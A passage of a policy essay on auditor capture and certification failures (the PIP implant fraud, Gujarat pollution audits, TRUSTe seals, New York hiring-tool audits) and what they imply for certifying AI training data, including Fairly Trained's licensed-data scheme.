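Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million of the implants at issue between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a government designates to assess medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification group.

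In October 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking its implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file for PIP's silicone implant and approved it in March 2004. The file specified a gel made by Nusil, but TÜV did not certify that any particular implant contained that gel. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company never tested the implants.

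From October 2002 PIP was filling implants with a different, unapproved silicone. According to the chronology in the judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in the month the fraud began, and again in 2004 and 2007. It issued a second design certificate in May 2009. Over twelve years it carried out 13 checks at PIP without recording a breach. In March 2010 the French health-products agency inspected the company for two days and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. About 30,000 women in France had received PIP implants, and by 2018 more than 18,000 of them had had the implants removed.

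#### How PIP passed its audits

TÜV told PIP's management about each visit in advance, as a commercial court in Toulon later noted. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. PIP also deleted purchases of that gel from its computerised records and gave the auditors complete design files, batch records and production instructions, all of which described the approved gel.

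PIP neglected to falsify its records of the Nusil gel that it was supposed to be buying. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. Anyone who compared purchases with production would have had to ask what was inside the implants, and a call to Nusil would have confirmed that PIP had bought no gel that year.

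TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it looks in hindsight, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate one type of implant from the rest of PIP's output, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also argued that reported ruptures gave no warning, because the cumulative rate stayed around 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, anyone relying only on reported failures would have noticed the substitution years late.

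#### What the auditor had to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive on medical devices required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records (*The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017). It must, however, take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but left national law to decide when those people can claim compensation.

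Under this rule, an auditor need not open the purchase ledger until something looks wrong, but at PIP the sign of trouble was in the purchase ledger. The directive allowed TÜV to make surprise visits at any time but did not require them, and a manufacturer can get past a certifier that makes only scheduled visits by preparing for each one.

National courts then reached opposite results. In Germany, 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023. TÜV Rheinland says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

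French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the Toulon court ordered it to pay each claimant 3,000 euros, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision in 2018 because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to its sales, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) summarises a parallel case in which the Aix court found against TÜV and admitted the claims of 13,456 women. The court rejected the claims of 6,205 others because their papers did not establish that they had received the certified model. Two years later, lawyers for 13 women announced awards averaging 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders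 Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. The French judges avoided the circularity in the EU ruling by relying on what TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators. The auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and that they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department. They therefore had access to evidence of a problem, which justified an unannounced visit that would have uncovered the gel.

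The court nevertheless annulled the part of the Aix ruling that set the extent of TÜV's liability. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the European conformity mark from April 2001. But PIP began using the unapproved gel only in late 2002, and TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy at its audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The dates matter to the claimants because even a faultless audit that November could not have helped a woman who received her implants in 2003.

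The Cour de cassation sent what remained of the case to the appeal court in Lyon, along with other PIP cases it had decided that day. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that Lyon's judgments can be appealed. The Cour de cassation's latest rulings on the certifier's liability date from 31 January and 5 June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that could have allowed it to detect the defect.

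The criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and counted TÜV among the victims, so it would be unfair to treat TÜV as an accomplice. That makes the case more troubling for certification, because PIP needed only a certifier that scheduled its visits in advance and believed PIP's documents.

### The same failures with training data

A data standard might require a developer to record where each dataset came from, who approved it and which filters it passed through. Engineers with a deadline will skip some of these entries, and someone will reconstruct them in the week before the audit. Even if the reconstructed entries are accurate, they can't have guided any decisions about the data, because the developer made those decisions before the entries existed. PIP's staff and the Chinese suppliers had to do some work to keep up the appearance of compliance, whereas a developer can have a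 language model draft plausible records for a hundred datasets in an afternoon.

A developer could do what PIP did by having one dataset certified and training on another. This would be easier than hiding physical gel before each visit, as PIP had to, because the developer only has to give the auditor a different folder. It may even happen by accident, if engineers move to a newer version of the dataset and nobody tells the compliance staff.

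The nearest equivalent to PIP's purchase ledger is the log of the training run, which records how much text the model processed. If the certified dataset contains 2 billion tokens and the developer reports a single pass through it, but the log shows 3 billion, the extra billion may have come from other data. As with TÜV's old stock and cancelled orders, there can be innocent explanations, such as a second pass through part of the dataset. The check would also miss a substitute dataset of the same size. And under a rule like the one in the Schmitt case, the auditor would have no duty to open the log until something else raised suspicion.

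Changes made after the auditor's visit are likely to be a bigger problem for data than they were for factories, even among honest developers. A valve maker may run the same production line for years, but a developer that fine-tunes its chatbot every month and has one audit a year shows the auditor one version in twelve. PIP's March 2004 design certificate was valid for five years. A data certificate with the same term would still be valid after dozens of updates to the model it was meant to describe.

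## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

PIP, the breast-implant maker, chose its own certifier but still had to deceive it. Other auditors pass clients they suspect of falling short of the standard, or avoid finding out whether they do. This is called auditor capture. The auditor serves the company's interests, usually because the company chooses and pays it. A captured certifier could certify training data that lack the required property even when an honest check would have been easy.

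### Why strict auditors lose business

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10,000 euros a year on each client and usually keeps a client for five years. A client that fails its audit will hire someone else next time, so an honest failing report costs the auditor about 50,000 euros. If the auditor falsely passes the client, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing its licence, which is worth 2 million euros, so the false pass is cheaper, with an expected cost of 20,000 euros. If a regulator repeated one audit in five and withdrew the licence of any auditor it caught, that expected cost would rise to 400,000 euros. If the client couldn't dismiss the auditor, an honest failing report would cost the auditor nothing.

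An auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe or forging anything. It can schedule two days instead of four, or accept an explanation that a stricter auditor would have checked. A less thorough audit is also cheaper, and a client that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for more. Strict auditors then lose business to lenient ones, even if most auditors would prefer to be honest.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

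The strongest evidence on auditor capture comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid, then measured the effects on audits and pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler gases and report the readings to the regulator.

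Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements that they had never taken. This happened even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. Each four-person audit team had to hold degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

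#### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

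In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000. Late that year the researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

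#### What the auditors reported

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter from boilers, while the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the backchecks found only 19 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows compliance without standing out.

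The gap was not confined to particulates. Across all the air and water pollutants, Duflo and colleagues' results imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still misreported some readings. They put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

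In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these 15 firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform than at the plants that had hired them, which suggests that the difference between the systems was not simply due to better auditors volunteering for the reformed one.

Changing auditors' incentives achieved a great deal in Gujarat. It might have achieved little if, as Max Bazerman and co-authors argued, auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. However, random assignment also gave the Gujarat auditors less chance to become involved with a client.

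#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. They prefer the larger figure because those plants had long records of violations, which suggests the extreme readings were real.

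Although average pollution fell, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and most of their improvement took place above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit.

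A pass-or-fail certificate would have missed most of this improvement, because a plant that cuts its pollution from twelve times the limit to four times fails both audits. The penalties mattered as much as the truthful reports. Plants had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could disconnect their electricity, and they would have had much less reason if the accurate readings had gone to someone who couldn't act on them.

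#### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would be valuable even with backchecks. An auditor assigned at random would still invent readings if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

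Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, which provides some separate evidence on the effect of that pay. Reported pollution at plants in the reform then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, as one would expect if auditors had become more candid. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

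The experiment lasted two years in one state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300.

### Evidence from other audit markets

Large brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for locked fire exits, child labour and other breaches of their codes of conduct. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits by one large auditing firm, at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

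Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the factory or its agent paid, they recorded 8 per cent fewer, or about 5.9. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, which supports rotating auditors. Better-trained teams recorded more violations, by about 2 per cent for each extra training course. All-female teams recorded 6 per cent more than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7 per cent more. Auditors found only slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance, so surprise alone may not help as much as the PIP case suggests.

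Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. But a factory may be more willing to pay for an audit when it expects to do well, and nobody repeated the audits to see how many violations each team had missed.

The effect of payment is small compared with the change in Gujarat. One likely reason is that one firm did all the audits and had to keep the brands' trust whoever paid for a visit. The data therefore can't show what a factory would gain by choosing a more lenient firm.

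#### Competition among vehicle testers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied vehicle emissions testing in New York State, where drivers could freely choose which private garage tested their car. Garages couldn't compete on the price of a test, so they had a reason to compete on leniency. A driver whose car passes may come back for years of repairs and servicing.

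Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor increased leniency, up to about the sixth. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

The researchers had no independent second test of each car, but they think differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the results. They also cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. A garage can cheat by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's, and an AI developer could similarly submit a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on.

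A dozen certifiers competing for AI developers' business could produce less reliable certificates than two or three would. Competition between suppliers usually lowers prices and improves service, but a developer paying for certification may regard an easy pass as good service.

#### Websites with a privacy seal

Lenient certification can also attract the wrong applicants. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million popular websites.

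Edelman judged the sites using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 5.4 per cent of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without it.

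A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. This is a selection effect, because sites that planned to send their users lots of junk mail had much to gain from looking respectable and could easily get the seal.

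TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a site to change anything.

When Edelman's findings first circulated, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it received the seal. Both accounts may be right, because certification could have improved each site a little while attracting sites that were worse than average. SiteAdvisor also didn't test for compliance with TRUSTe's rules, under which a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. But visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and TRUSTe's marketing encouraged them to.

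Certifiers paid by the companies they certify don't always produce this result. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, charged similar fees but examined its applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1 per cent, failed SiteAdvisor's tests, although the number is too small to prove that the seal marked better sites. Its checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman counted them. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

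### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use AI software to score or rank job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and no one has to stop using the tool because of a low ratio.

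Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched 391 employers' websites for the published audits and found them on only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can claim to be exempt by saying that its recruiters barely use the score.

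For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, probably because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

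These findings mostly concern missing audits, and none of the researchers repeated the bias tests, so the findings can't show whether the auditors who did report were accurate. They do show how an employer can avoid an unwelcome result by deciding that the law doesn't apply, without corrupting anyone. Similarly, in Gujarat, around 30 per cent of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues' results suggest that, under the old system, the plants that didn't submit audits included especially dirty ones.

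### Who will audit AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The auditors will assess the companies' safety controls, not certify their training data, but data certifiers would probably compete for the same clients.

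The companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. They have to choose them a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms. Still, without these definitions, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out its largest risks.

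Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties to developers and submit their work to independent quality review. Disclosure would have changed little in Gujarat, where everyone already knew that plants paid their auditors. Independent review is more promising, as long as the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of only reading the auditor's file.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, says developers may commission outside assessments at whatever times and depths are likely to be most informative. This makes sense when a company wants to learn about its own model, but it leaves the company with too many decisions when the purpose is to reassure other people.

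#### The American proposals

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and the industry's own plans. It says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but it calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, partly because it is hard to build tests that measure what the assessor intends. This makes the Gujarat reform harder to copy. If two teams sample the same waste pipe with the same equipment and get widely different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, but two teams could honestly reach different conclusions about an AI system.

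The proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. A federal bill, GAAIA, would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants responded to truthful audits because they faced real penalties, so independent audits may influence AI developers much less if the findings are only advisory.

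Fathom, a non-profit, promotes its own proposal for independent verification organisations. A government would license several of these private bodies, and developers could choose to have one verify their systems. The bodies would examine AI models directly, using their own methods, instead of confirming that a company had followed its stated procedures. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations and emphasises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would all be separate.

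That separation would prevent auditors from checking controls they had designed. But if developers can choose among the licensed verifiers, they can choose the most lenient, just as New York drivers could choose the most lenient licensed garage. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, and the threat did not keep auditors there honest.

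Connecticut's pilot of independent verification organisations could help settle this. The state could assign verifiers to some developers at random, let others choose their own, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. If the state only counts how many developers pass, it will learn little about how strict the verifiers were.

#### The British roadmap

The UK government has focused on auditors' competence. In its 2025 policy paper *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the technology department (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

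The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the UK Accreditation Service had not accredited any certifications for AI assurance. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government judged in its AI assurance roadmap that the market was too young for general requirements for certifying audit firms. It therefore started with individual auditors. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body, describes plans for a professional certification or register. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, is leading this work within a wider consortium.

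Training should help, and Short and colleagues' results suggest that better-trained auditors record more problems. But Gujarat's auditors already had the right degrees and renewed their certification every two years, and the same firms reported far more accurately when the plant neither chose nor paid them. A professional register won't produce the same improvement unless it also changes how auditors get their work or regularly removes people whose audits prove wrong.

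Someone would have to pay for a different arrangement. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the current approach to assessments unsustainable and proposes a way to fund independent ones. If developers had no say in how the money was spent, it could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's central pool.

### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor has much more to lose than one client's fee. If people learn that its certificates are worthless, nobody will want to buy them, and anyone who relied on a false certificate may sue.

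Some evidence supports this. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found signs that Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. They also accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large firms, since each has a more valuable reputation to protect. The modest effect of payment at the auditing firm that Short and colleagues studied fits that view.

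The public wants auditors to be accurate, but many clients want them to be lenient, and the clients choose the auditor. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency brought auditors work. The regulator distrusted the audits so much that it barely reviewed them, but plants kept buying them because the law required an audit.

The public can also take years to notice that a certifier's members have become less trustworthy. TRUSTe started with respectable members. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 it had certified by January 1998, but by January 2006 it had 1,554 members, of which 3.4 per cent were untrustworthy. Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Visitors who remembered the early members may have kept trusting the seal, which would have made it attractive to worse sites. Meanwhile BBBOnLine, the stricter certifier, stayed small.

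Reputation works better when whoever chooses the auditor also bears the losses from a mistake. An insurer that must pay for an AI system's failures wants to know about them beforehand. According to techUK, insurers have begun to consider assurance when deciding what to cover, and investors and purchasing departments are asking for it too. But if they accept whatever report the developer has bought, they create demand for certificates but not for strict ones. They would do better to commission the audit themselves, as the brands did in many of the factory audits.

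Liability has been a weak threat so far. The PIP litigation has lasted more than a decade, and courts in different countries have reached opposite results. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, according to the law firm Hunton. That is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped, while it charged some sites thousands of dollars a year.

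Edelman suggests that certifiers could face negligence claims when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. These claims would make a false pass more expensive for the certifier, but they would be harder to prove for training data than for breast implants. A surgeon can remove an implant, and a laboratory can test the gel. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice would have to prove that the certified dataset contained harmful material, that a careful auditor would have found it, and that this material led to the answer, rather than something else in the model's training.

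## Fairly Trained: certifying that training data were licensed

In January 2024, the non-profit Fairly Trained launched a training data certificate for companies that make generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, music or speech. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned two months earlier from Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because the company trained on copyrighted work without asking the owners. Stability AI and many other developers rely on fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Fairly Trained certifies that the owners consented, so it won't certify a model that depends on fair use, even if a court would accept the argument.

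### What an applicant has to show

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be licensed by contract with someone entitled to license them, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. A contract with a record label or picture library is enough, so the developer doesn't have to ask each songwriter.

The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on and to any model that generated synthetic training data. Developers often fine-tune on conversations that another company's chatbot wrote, for example, and those conversations don't qualify if the chatbot was trained on scraped web pages.

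The developer must also check that its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and keep records of the data behind each training run. It describes this in a written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and sometimes asks for more information, but nobody inspects the training files. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an interview from the scheme's first months, Newton-Rex called the scheme largely "trust-based" and said, "We don't come in and dive into your systems".

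First-year fees range from $650 for a company with revenue under $100,000 to $6,500 for one with more than $10 million. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year. Between reviews, it expects companies to report any change in their data practices that would disqualify them, and it can withdraw a certificate if it learns of such a change another way.

The non-profit Fairly Trained can certify a whole company or just one of its models. An image generator may combine three models trained on different data, so a badge for one could mislead users about the others. In August 2024 Fairly Trained therefore introduced a separate badge for single models (*Updating our individual model certification*). Companies that hold it must tell users which parts of the product are not certified.

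#### How far trust can go

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, also relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and charged similar fees, and its members turned out to be less trustworthy than other websites. Newton-Rex had a reason to expect better of Fairly Trained. He told Scientific American that companies that train without permission are "pretty open about it". A developer that believes scraping is lawful has little reason to hide that it scrapes.

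That reason is weaker now. *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying of protected material for training was not fair use. The law is still unsettled, since that case did not involve generative AI and Matulionyte notes that two American judgments in 2025 accepted fair use for generative models in some circumstances. But companies now take a bigger risk if they admit to scraping, and a claim to have avoided it is better advertising than it used to be. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes music AI companies filling their press releases with talk of ethics and transparency. As the claim becomes more valuable, more companies will be tempted to make it falsely.

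Fairly Trained could check a submission with little effort by asking the licensors whether they signed the contracts, much as a call to the gel manufacturer would have exposed PIP. This would catch an invented licence, but not 50,000 scraped songs that the developer left off its list.

Fairly Trained has one advantage over the auditors in Gujarat. Applicants pay it, but its public supporters include Universal Music Group, the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers, which want developers to buy licences and would object to lenient certificates. But it is not entirely separate from the companies it certifies. According to Infinite Album, a certified music company, Fairly Trained's advisers include Tom Gruber, who co-founded LifeScore, one of the first nine companies to receive the certificate. Advisers may have no say over individual applications.

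### Who holds the certificate

By August 2024, Fairly Trained had announced certificates for 16 companies. Twelve make music or soundscapes, two work mainly with voices, one generates images, and one, 273 Ventures, makes a language model called KL3M. An undated list on Fairly Trained's website names 13 of the 16. The other three may have let their certificates lapse, or the list may be incomplete.

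None of the largest AI developers is among them. Newton-Rex approached smaller companies first because they could move faster, but he also said that many of the largest could not have met the standard.

The first nine companies held certificates on the day the scheme launched, so the public badge can't have led them to license their data. Some were unlikely to do anything else. Rightsify is a music-licensing business, and Frostbite Orckings, a virtual metal band, trains its AI on material its own team created. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* reports that KL3M received its certificate about two months after the launch, and KL3M's developer had almost certainly chosen the data before then.

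This is a selection effect, and Fairly Trained intended it. It says on its home page that consumers deserve to know which companies consider creators' consent important.

Certification may also cause companies to change their training data. The Authors Guild argues that the certificate gives companies an incentive to train on licensed data, and a later applicant may have replaced some scraped files to qualify. But none of Fairly Trained's announcements mentions a company that did so.

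The music generator Suno did change its data, but because of lawsuits. It had admitted training its early models on huge amounts of music scraped without permission. Warner Music Group and other major labels sued it in 2024, and Warner settled in November 2025. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) cites the company's chief product officer as saying that its newest models learned from data licensed by its partners and from user data. Sony and Universal are still suing. A lawsuit from the major labels can cost a company far more than lacking a badge would.

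An outside check could still be useful at Suno. Neither company has disclosed how many songs Warner supplied. The chief product officer also said the new models drew on "the accumulation of all the learnings" from earlier work, which could mean engineering experience or music generated by the older models. Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data would require Suno to explain which.

### What licensed text changes in a model

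When Fairly Trained began, Newton-Rex knew of no large language model that could qualify. Researchers have since tested how much a developer gives up by training only on text it clearly has the right to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates and old books.

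To isolate the effect of the data, they trained seven identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on their filtered collection beat the models trained on three other datasets meant to contain only openly licensed text, including KL3M's, on every benchmark. It also beat a model trained on the Pile, an older and partly unlicensed collection, on all but two benchmarks. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, did best on most benchmarks, but the model trained on the licensed collection led on tests of scientific and academic knowledge.

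Kandpal and colleagues then trained a full-sized model, Comma, with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It outperformed models with similar training budgets, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially good at programming but weaker on two tests of everyday common sense, one of which depends heavily on text about hobbies, sport and personal life. People write about those things on blogs, which seldom carry an open licence.

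The larger drawback is that there is less licensed text. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as Comma, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored higher on most tests. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. A developer that wants to compete with the largest models would run out of openly licensed text long before it ran out of web pages.

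In the comparison with KL3M, both datasets consist of text that their makers believed they had the right to use. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a formal protocol for selecting text based on legal rights and consent. The protocol excludes text under the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses, so KL3M's data come almost entirely from government documents. In the experiment with small models, each model processed the same number of tokens, so the amount of training can't explain why KL3M's data did worse. The models differed because the texts covered different subjects, and a certificate that both datasets' developers could earn would not have revealed this.

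#### Copying protected works

These benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not how often a model reproduces protected works, which is the behaviour that licensing is most likely to change. Training only on licensed text should prevent nearly all copying of long passages from other works, since a model can hardly reproduce a novel it wasn't trained on. Some copying would remain because openly licensed documents can quote protected books.

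A model trained on licensed works can still reproduce them verbatim. Many open licences allow this only with credit to the author, but Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to particular training texts is still an unsolved research problem. They also removed near-duplicate documents, partly because duplicates make models memorise more. A developer that repeats licensed text because it is scarce may therefore get a model that reproduces more of it.

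Whether the training data were licensed could be most of what matters for a music generator, though a hospital choosing a chatbot has other concerns. A record label wants to know whether the generator will produce something close to its songs, and the certificate is useful evidence about that.

#### Permission, honesty and safety

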